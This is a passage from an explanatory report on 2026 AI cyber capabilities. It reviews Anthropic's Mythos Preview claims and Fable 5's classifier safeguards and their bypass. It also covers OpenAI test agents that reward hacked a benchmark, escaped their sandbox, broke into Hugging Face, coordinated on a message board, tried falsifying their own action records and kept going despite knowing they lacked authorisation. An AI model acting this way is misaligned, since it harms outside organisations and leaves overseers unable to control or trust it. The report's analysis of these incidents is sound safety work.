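The security specialists Schneier and Lie, and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic had not said how often the model raised false alarms. A tool that reports ten imaginary flaws for every real one may waste more time than it saves. The 89% figure concerns how serious the flaws were, so it doesn't settle this.

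The objection is weaker for flaws in how a program uses its memory, because a standard checking tool can confirm them automatically. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 such reports from Opus 4.6, all were real. Confirming other kinds of flaw takes a person's judgement.

On 22 May, Anthropic published an update with the same title, *Project Glasswing* (2026). It reports that reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, examined 1,752 findings in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to deserve the rating. The rest, more than a third, were either false or less serious than the model had claimed. These figures also come from Anthropic, but they are much less favorable than the 89% from April.

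The software's maintainers rated the flaws as less severe than Claude did. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reviews Anthropic's public ledger of flaws nearly five months into the project. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity classes and the maintainers put 51.3% there. Maintainers also consider whether an attacker can reach the faulty code, which may explain some of the difference.

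The ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed, 245 as withdrawn and 2,096 as reported but not yet fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws, up from 97 in May, and Garrity could not reconcile the two totals. By either count, maintainers had fixed less than 2% of the 26,153 suspected flaws the project had found by then.

Garrity doubts Anthropic's rate of true findings because the ledger has more withdrawn reports than fixed flaws. This comparison is a little unfair, since rejecting a report usually takes less time than fixing a flaw. Withdrawn and duplicate reports made up 9% of the ledger, and the final share depends on how the 2,096 open cases turn out.

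The flaws can be real even though few have been repaired. Somebody has to reproduce each one, write it up and design a fix that breaks nothing else, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Slow repairs also give other people time to find the same flaws. Eighteen of the flaws in the ledger were fixed before Anthropic reported them.

### What Mozilla and curl found

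Mozilla had the most impressive result, fixing 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. According to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, Mozilla considered the model as good as elite human researchers. The model had not found any entirely new kinds of flaw.

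The model reported five flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug with no effect on security, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools at finding flaws.

These experiences are compatible. Curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI tools on it, so there was little left to find. Most software has been checked far less.

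Mozilla's tenfold increase is harder to interpret, because Project Glasswing also led people to search harder. If one search in a hundred finds a flaw, running 10,000 searches instead of 1,000 will find about a hundred flaws instead of ten, even with the same model. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations published 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 than the 2025 average. It says $100 million of free use could explain much of the rise. It concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's clearer advantages were fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws mattered.

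### What the 181 Firefox exploits show

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different tasks. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the sceptics' arguments, compares finding a flaw to noticing a weakness in a padlock's design, and exploiting it to making a pick that opens the lock. The Firefox test measured exploitation. Mythos Preview was given flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found and Mozilla had already fixed, and had to turn them into attacks.

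According to a footnote, the test used an imitation of the part of Firefox that handles web pages, without the browser's sandbox or other layers of defence. The sandbox is supposed to stop an attacker who has taken over a web page from reaching the rest of the computer. When Anthropic reported the exploits that Opus 4.6 had written under similar conditions, it conceded that Firefox's full defences would have been effective against them. The 181 successes therefore do not show that the model could break into a computer running the full browser. The figure also counts successful attempts, several of which may have used the same flaw.

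But Opus 4.6 also worked without the sandbox in its way, so the missing defences don't explain the gap between 181 and 2.

Sceptics had a better point about CyberGym, a public benchmark on which Mythos Preview's gain over Opus 4.6 looks like an ordinary improvement from one model to the next. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports scores of 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI gives Opus 4.6 a later, corrected score of 74%, which makes the improvement smaller.

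However, CyberGym gives the model a description of a known flaw and asks only for an input that makes the program crash, which is often just the beginning of an exploit. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps, and a model gets each step right as often as it succeeds on CyberGym. A model that scores 66.6% would finish the exploit 1.7% of the time (0.666^10), and one that scores 83.1% would finish 15.7% of the time (0.831^10), about nine times as often. Real exploits don't consist of ten equally hard steps, but the example shows how a modest gain on short tasks can become a large one on long tasks. CyberGym also has little room left for higher scores. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of its problems are described too vaguely to solve, so even a perfect model could not score much above 95%.

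Other tests support Anthropic here. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. One of the benchmarks, ExploitBench, keeps the standard protections on, but it tests only attacks inside the browser's sandbox, not escapes from it. It is also somewhat less independent than it looks, because Anthropic supported its development.

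Exploit writing matters even if attackers never discover a new flaw. When a maintainer publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. Turning that into an attack used to take a skilled person days or weeks, which gave everyone else time to install the update. Carlini and colleagues describe an attack, built from published Linux flaws, that gives an ordinary user full control of the machine. The model produced it in under a day for less than $2,000. If others can do the same, an organisation that installs updates once a month will be open to attack between updates.

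### One faulty function, or a whole codebase

The most cited reply to Anthropic came from AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding flaws. Its founder, Fort, reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small public models recovered much of the analysis Anthropic had showcased. All eight models he tried recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. Schneier and Marcus were among those who quoted the report.

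Fort's models had an easier task. He gave them the one function that contained the flaw, told them it handled data from the network, and asked them to assess its security. Some of his tests included a stronger hint, such as a suggestion to consider "wraparound behavior", which the OpenBSD crash relies on. Even so, only one of the eight models worked out the whole OpenBSD flaw, and another called the code robust. Fort acknowledges these limits and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would find if they searched on their own.

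Searching a whole codebase is harder mainly because nearly all of the code is sound, and partly because there is more to read. A model that finds every flaw is of little use if it also flags everything else. After a reader raised this point, Fort gave the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. He ran six of the models three times each, and 12 of those 18 runs raised a false alarm, as a commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* noted.

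Suppose a codebase has 10,000 functions, and ten of them are faulty. A model that catches all ten but also flags two thirds of the sound ones produces 6,670 alarms, of which 6,660 are false. A person would have to read 667 reports, on average, to find each flaw. If the model wrongly flagged only 1% of the sound functions, it would produce about 110 alarms, and roughly one in eleven would be real. The two-thirds rate is probably too high for ordinary code, because a freshly repaired function looks very much like a faulty one. A test on faulty code alone can't distinguish a model that recognizes flaws from one that flags everything.

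Fort answers that the surrounding system can do the narrowing and filter out the mistakes, and he thinks it matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, but he has some evidence for his view. Since mid-2025, the company's system has found more than 180 confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects, using models from several developers. They include all 12 flaws repaired in one release of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. This is stronger evidence than the test with isolated functions, because the system had to find the flaws in real software.

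The FreeBSD exploit needed a payload of over 1,000 bytes, but the attack had room for only about 304 bytes at a time, so Mythos Preview split the payload across 15 separate requests. When Fort explained the problem to the small models, none proposed this solution, though some proposed other methods that he considered plausible but did not test. He had given them no tools, and they might have done better with a computer to experiment on. His report weakens the idea that only Mythos Preview could find such flaws, but it provides little evidence against the claim about exploits.

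### Attacks on a simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that doesn't sell AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to get from first exploration to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that the model was the first to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment.

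AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version, tested in May, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. If both versions had a 45% chance of finishing it on each attempt, a gap of three or more would appear in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement. Epoch AI adds that Glasswing's members had the stronger version from the beginning, so the April test understated what Anthropic had given them.

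AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody has gained access, but it can't say whether well-defended ones would withstand the model. Its test networks were small, with no defensive software and no staff looking for intruders. The model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, and AISI had already let it into the network. However, the results may understate the model's ability, because AISI limited how much text it could process in each attempt and performance was still rising at the limit.

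GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Some sceptics argued that OpenAI had released a model as good as Mythos Preview and no disaster had followed. The comparison was fair for the version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April, but not for the stronger version that Anthropic had restricted.

### Which claims have held up

| Anthropic's claim in April | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
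| Thousands of serious vulnerabilities | Mostly confirmed | Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 by late May. The total depends on extrapolation and on the partners' own counts. |
| 181 working Firefox exploits against 2 | Confirmed as a jump in skill, untested against a complete browser | Other benchmarks also show a large gain, but the test left out Firefox's main defences. |
| Experts agree with 89% of its severity ratings | Weakened | Agreement was much lower in the larger review and among maintainers. |
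| A leap in finding flaws | Weakened | Earlier models and other companies' systems already found many, and spending rose with the new model. |
| Untrained people can get working exploits | Untested | The evidence is Anthropic's account of its own engineers. |
| Too dangerous for general release | Untested | The public never had the model without safeguards. |

The last verdict can't be much firmer, because if withholding the model prevented attacks, there are no attacks to show that withholding it was necessary. Epoch AI judges that wide access would probably have forced software users to install patches much faster or suffer more successful attacks. That forecast is reasonable given the model's improvement at writing exploits, and it is considerably less dramatic than some of the headlines.

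### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and a suspension

On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to the public. On 9 June, it released a successor in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small number of trusted Glasswing partners, for defensive work.

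The main safeguard on Fable 5 is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. They block clearly harmful requests, such as for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as to search code for vulnerabilities. To leave a margin for error, they also block many requests that are probably harmless. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported at the launch that a weaker model, Opus 4.8, would answer the blocked requests. Anthropic also trained Fable 5 to refuse dangerous tasks and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

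Three days after the launch, the American government imposed export controls on both models. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* attributes the order to the Department of Commerce. Anthropic had to exclude foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. It could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was that Amazon researchers had found a way to phrase requests that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had exposed no capability unique to Mythos.

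Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the bypass minor. Its defence also resembles AISLE's argument from April that cheap models can recognise many of the same flaws. Anthropic can consistently say that its model is exceptional but this output wasn't, because the model's exceptional ability is building difficult exploits. But the episode makes it harder to treat a list of discovered vulnerabilities as proof that a model is dangerous, whether the list comes from Amazon or Anthropic.

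The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had added a classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. Anthropic reported that government testers considered the safeguards extremely strong, and that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, a single trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. It doesn't expect any model to be completely jailbreak-proof.

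The suspension also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant for, and partners outside the United States were still waiting for access when the controls ended. On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single restricted group with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. Project Glasswing's members move to the level called Specialized Access.

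## Hugging Face, 2026: a break-in by OpenAI's test agents

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had got into part of its production systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company blamed "an autonomous AI agent system" but could not identify the model behind it. Five days later OpenAI said the models were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and the agents had left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face in search of a way to pass the test.

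Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, whereas people chose the targets in the espionage campaigns of 2025 and 2026. The break-in was a case of overreach, like the gym booking, but it involved hundreds of agents and a company's production systems.

### A test with impossible tasks

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must produce a working exploit, which it proves by retrieving a flag, a piece of secret data from the system under attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that agents were told they could use only the specified flaw and that any other method would fail. OpenAI had invited the three to investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and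 Ryan Greenblatt works for another, Redwood Research.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI built for internal use, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that the company trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It relied on a sandbox to keep them off the internet. The agents had a lot of autonomy, with some runs lasting for days, but were supposed to have few permissions.

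The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its 898 tasks are impossible because the program can't be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer for 198 tasks, or 22%. Even 30% would be about 270 tasks, so if the creators' estimate is right, models had correctly answered at least 70 impossible ones. Agents may have got some of those answers by a forbidden route, or the estimate may be too high.

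Either way, the unsolved tasks were central to the incident. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Since 198 tasks were unsolved and 700 were solved, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one ((0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47).

### Two months of warnings

The agents had shown similar behaviour since May. Most of these dates come from OpenAI's report.

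| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note for other agents on a shared service that supplied them with software. |
| 26 May | Agents used the service to reach the internet. Around this time an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and going online without permission. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test and advised that they didn't need to stop the test. |
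| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the service, and shut it down. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests with a rebuilt service. |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and started a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents and told Hugging Face. |
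| 21 July | OpenAI told the public. |

The isolation failed because the agents found flaws in the shared service, some of them previously unknown. The release notes for a repaired version list eight flaws credited to OpenAI (Willison, 2026). OpenAI says that its incident response leaders did not see the significance of the agents' message board in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

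Press accounts disagree about how long the attack lasted because they measure between different events. Hugging Face first wrote of "a weekend", which was 11 and 12 July. Its later technical account, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, puts the agents' time inside its systems at about two and a half days. This fits OpenAI's record of first successful access early on 11 July, since Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. The same account covers about four and a half days of actions, from 9 to 13 July, because it includes the agents' earlier preparations on somebody else's computer.

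METR counts about a week from the launch of the test, while CyberScoop goes back more than two months, to the first signs of the behaviour in May. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days* is about how long OpenAI took to notice. Nine days passed between the first access and 20 July.

### The victim noticed first

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of those alerts revealed the intrusion. Its staff then asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attacker's logs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. OpenAI had turned off such safeguards for the attacking agents. To continue the analysis, Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers.

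On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alarm went off because agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. These attacks had not contributed to the Hugging Face break-in, but while investigating them, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

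### What the agents reached

The agents ran commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face and gained administrator-level access to one of its computer clusters. They copied four private code repositories and took credentials for cloud services, the company's private network and its internal messaging. They also read private datasets, including a 731 MB benchmark file from a user's account. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code in one place to controlling machines in several clusters.

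The agents also affected customers of two other companies. They stored files in one customer's account at a storage company that OpenAI does not name, and took over another customer's program at Modal, which rents out computing power. Modal said that the agents had not compromised its platform.

Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets and applications it hosts, and it verified that its published software was clean. An agent proposed a change to private code, but the change never went into use. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it was still checking whether the attack had affected any customers' or partners' data.

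To recover, Hugging Face closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. It also reported the attack to the police. Neither company's report gives the cost of this work. The figure of about $400,000 in METR's report is the value of the free computing that OpenAI gave the investigators, not the cost of recovery.

Hugging Face's defences were only partly responsible for ending the attack. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR could not find out why.

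### One attacker, or seven hundred

OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests. According to Wijk and colleagues, roughly 1,200 used the message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Assuming OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most about 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack.

The rate was much higher among agents already on the board. METR counted 533 that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined. The board probably drew agents into the attack by supplying tools, passwords and requests for help. But it also attracted agents that were already looking for a way round their tasks, so a randomly chosen agent might have been less likely to join.

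Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, which are steps such as running a command. METR counted agents and messages instead, so its figures aren't directly comparable. The attack looked to Hugging Face like the work of a single intruder. The company's summary, reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, refers throughout to "the agent".

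### What they were looking for

In that summary, Hugging Face concluded that the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI's report also describes agents looking for solutions online. METR's investigators, who could read what the agents had written before each action, found that most seemed to be looking instead for information about how the test was scored.

The agents' written reasoning shows what led to the break-in. Within hours, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without exploiting anything. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the time at four hours. But the agents had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and inferred from it that a second check would look at how they had obtained the flag, so they searched for ways to make a forbidden answer look legitimate. Some experimented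 with falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found small tests of this in about 7% of the transcripts. Others looked for details of the scoring program, which they thought Hugging Face might have.

OpenAI was not running the second check. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated, so it did not need to attack Hugging Face even to cheat.

METR's evidence on the agents' motives is suggestive but imprecise. A language model sorted the reasons that 100 agents gave around the time they joined. It classified 97 agents as interested in the scoring and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It labelled the scoring as the main reason for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. These categories overlap, because a record of someone else's attempt could reveal either a solution or how the scoring worked. The investigators also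 did not check the sorting in detail.

Hugging Face's conclusion was reasonable, since it could see which files the agents took but not their reasoning for choosing them. Dubach records in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a later edit replaced stronger wording about answer keys with a more cautious statement. The distinction matters little for security, because agents in both groups were trying to pass the test without doing the task.

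### How training on scores produces this behaviour

AI researchers call this reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a program scores each attempt. Training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring sequences of actions more likely. If copying a hidden answer gets the same score as solving the problem, training makes copying more likely too, whether or not the model feels anything about its score.

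Suppose a model tries to copy the answer in 1% of its attempts and works honestly in the rest. Copying succeeds 90% of the time and honest work 10%. If the developer trains the model to imitate its successful attempts, each round multiplies the odds of copying by nine, so copying rises to about 8% of attempts after one round, 45% after two and 88% after three. On an impossible task, honest work never succeeds, so every successful attempt involves forbidden copying.

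Real training is less lopsided than this, because developers try to detect and remove such shortcuts. But OpenAI found that it had missed some. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no function for this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time from there and was also rewarded. In a training run that contributed to the research model, such probing became more common over time.

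These habits can persist in a test that doesn't train the model. They also explain why an agent would work so hard to satisfy a check that didn't exist. Training had favoured actions that got past checks, and the agent had described a check in its own text.

### How independent METR's account is

METR's report is the best public evidence about what the agents did, though OpenAI set the terms of the investigation. Fortune (2026) notes that the company asked the investigators to look only at the days around the attack. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their text. They took no fee, but they admit that some of their decisions about the draft were affected by the possibility that a report like theirs could discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

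The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. It made several errors that they caught only later. The broad findings are more reliable than the percentages, because many transcripts and messages support those findings and Hugging Face reconstructed the break-in separately.

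### Lost control, or ordinary negligence?

The journalist Shakeel Hashim and the computer scientist Stuart Russell saw the incident as a developer losing control of capable systems. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot".

The sceptical view, held by Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, the economist Christian Catalini and the computer scientist Cal Newport, and set out in a Lawfare essay, is that the break-in was ordinary negligence that people have described as a story about rogue machines. On this view, the story excuses the company by blaming the software, and flatters the product by implying that only a very capable program could have done all this.

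The public record contains plenty of evidence for their view. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had seized control of a shared service. It restarted the tests two days later, and by the next day the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI was not yet monitoring the written reasoning of agents in such tests, and says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also used a benchmark whose creators had warned that many tasks might be impossible.

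The charge of flattery has some support as well. On 21 July OpenAI attributed the attack partly to "an even more capable" pre-release model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Its August report describes the model mainly responsible as a research prototype, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never intended to release. That sounds much less like a preview of the next product. But the same report documents the ignored alert and the hurried restart, which are embarrassing for a company that sells agents to other businesses.

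The technology journalist Casey Newton has replied to the sceptics. METR's findings about what the agents did after they left the sandbox support his side most, because a company's carelessness about its sandbox doesn't explain why its software would attack somebody else.

A third interpretation is that the incident was a "normal accident". The sociologist Charles Perrow introduced this term in 1984 for disasters in which several small faults combine in a system too complex and fast for its operators to follow. OpenAI similarly blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", consisting of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

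This describes the mechanics well, but the events were not very surprising. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent, and in May its staff had seen agents leaving each other messages. METR adds that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too, so the behaviour may not be very rare. Perrow's theory also doesn't automatically excuse the operator. He concluded that some technologies, including nuclear power, were too dangerous to keep using.

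### Getting out and attacking somebody

The break-in required both a weak sandbox and agents that were disposed to attack. An ordinary faulty program in the same sandbox might have crashed or damaged some files, but it would not have searched the internet for Hugging Face passwords. If OpenAI had run the same agents in a sandbox with no way out, they would have kept trying to cheat, but Hugging Face would have been safe.

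Some agents wrote that the attack went beyond what they were authorised to do. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one agent that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. Between three and six considered reporting the activity to people, but none did.

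An agent's tendency to attack can also be its developer's fault. OpenAI's training rewarded agents for getting round obstacles, and the company didn't notice how common this behaviour had become until after the break-in. Negligence and loss of control are compatible, because a company can be negligent by building something it cannot control and then running it without adequate supervision.

The readings do lead to different remedies. If weak isolation was the main problem, competent security engineering should prevent a repeat. If the main problem was the agents' disposition, developers also need to change how they train agents, because better isolation will help only until agents can defeat it.

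OpenAI has some evidence that the agents' tendency to break into outside systems depends on their setup. In preliminary experiments, agents doing ExploitGym tasks were less than 1% as likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial programming agent. The risk also depends on the number of agents. If one agent in 1,000 attempts a break-in, 20,000 agents will make about 20 attempts on average. If the rate falls a hundredfold, the average falls to 0.2, but there is still an 18% chance of at least one attempt (1 − 0.99999^20,000 ≈ 0.18).

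This calculation assumes that agents act separately, but when agents share what they find, one success can be enough for all of them. In July, a single agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the message board, where hundreds of others could use them.

### What evidence would favour each reading

| If this is true | It favours | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's managers knew on 7 July that the agents could probably get out again | Negligence | OpenAI has published the alerts and the restart, but its report does not name who approved the restart or say what risk they expected. |
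| A competent security team would have stopped the agents with standard measures | Negligence | OpenAI lists the measures it has added since. METR was not allowed to assess the safeguards. |
| The agents defeated the isolation through flaws that nobody had known about | Loss of control | OpenAI reports several such flaws, and the maker of the service worked with it to reproduce and repair them. |
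| Agents attack outsiders even with solvable tasks and normal safeguards | Loss of control | OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that this is much rarer. No outsider has confirmed them in METR's report. |
| Training made break-ins more likely | Both | OpenAI has published rising rates of related behaviour for part of a training run. METR's investigation did not cover training. |

On the available facts, negligence best explains why the break-in happened when it did. OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests, and doing so would have prevented the break-in. But the agents also overcame a real barrier, using skills that an ordinary program lacks, and ignored an explicit restriction in their instructions. Leaving this out would give other developers too little reason to check how their own agents behave.

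### Should anyone say that an agent "went rogue"?

Part of the dispute is about wording. Critics of human-like language have good reason to dislike "rogue", because it suggests that the agents had turned against OpenAI, when they were still trying to pass its test. OpenAI prefers to call their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

In the transcripts, the agents sometimes write like people. On finding the message board, one wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", and others described helping their peers as altruistic. Such an exclamation is weak evidence that a language model feels excitement, because it learns to write from human text.

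But the July transcripts are more useful than the Replit agent's claim to have panicked, which it made only afterwards. OpenAI's agents wrote their reasoning before they acted, so an investigator can compare it with what they did next. When an agent writes a sentence such as "We should continue" and then keeps hacking, we learn something about how the system works, whether or not it feels anything.

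Avoiding the question of what an agent knows can also mislead. In late July Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and may not have considered its work cheating. But in the transcripts METR published a month later, agents explicitly stated that the attack was out of bounds. The models could correctly describe the limit and then cross it, which rules out the explanation that they had failed to recognise it, although their statements don't prove that an agent was conscious of wrongdoing.

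The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can reasonably say that a system wants or believes something if this helps us predict what it will do. By this test, "wanted" is useful shorthand for how the agents pursued the flag, because they tried new routes whenever an old one failed. Calling them hostile to Hugging Face would not be useful, since one agent obtained a key that would have let it delete or restart the company's machines and left them alone. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the intruder "wasn't trying to break things".

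Technical language can hide who was responsible, just as human-like words can. In its mostly dry, technical report, OpenAI concludes that "certain existing controls needed to be strengthened", without saying who should have strengthened them. Willison called the episode OpenAI's "accidental cyberattack" on Hugging Face. His phrase identifies the company responsible without claiming that it intended the attack or assuming anything about what the agents felt.

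## How often agents cause harm, and how often the claims outrun the record

GPT-2, EchoLeak, the espionage campaign, OpenClaw, Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face break-in all became well known because they were unusual, so they can't show how often agents do damage. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many times agents caused harm and how many times they could have. The first number is hard to establish, and companies rarely publish the second.

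### Other incidents of 2026

Developers' agents have also entered outside organisations other than Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta have both admitted that their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic's case is better documented. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the company's models attacked real organisations because it had set up some of its tests wrongly.

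The table leaves out the July break-in at Hugging Face.

| When, in 2026 | System | What it reached | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic's Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, in tests | Three outside organisations | A malicious software package ran on 15 systems |
| By June | OpenAI's agents | A German wiki for programmers | More than 15,000 edits, which moderators began deleting |
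| June | An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Unauthorised access, with no reported misuse |
| July | OpenAI agents in a separate test | Administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computer clusters | None reported outside OpenAI |
| Not stated | An OpenAI model trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task | A public code repository | A researcher's access token became public |
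| 20 September | An OpenAI agent in training | An outside chatbot, by getting round an internet filter | None reported |
| Not stated | Meta's AI systems | Not stated | Not stated |
| Reported in October | Alibaba's model Qwen3.8, in a sandboxed test | It tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing | None reported |

The September row comes from the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The last row relies on a claim by Cohere, which sells competing models, reported in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

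In most of these cases, the agents did little damage compared with what their access allowed. The break-in at Hugging Face also did no major damage to the company's systems or customers, though it required an emergency response, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. One reason is probably that the agents were trying to get better test scores, whereas a thief with the same access would have looked for something to sell.

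Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered the wiki case. They found that agents had used the site to exchange tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. Fortune (2026) reports that about half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, and that the activity stopped abruptly after people connected with OpenAI visited the site. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so the thousands of new ones were easy to spot for anyone who looked. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Eleven days later, it disclosed six more incidents and a new internal process for reporting such problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

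A rising number of disclosures is weak evidence that agents are misbehaving more often, because developers spent the autumn searching old records and some of what they found had happened months earlier.

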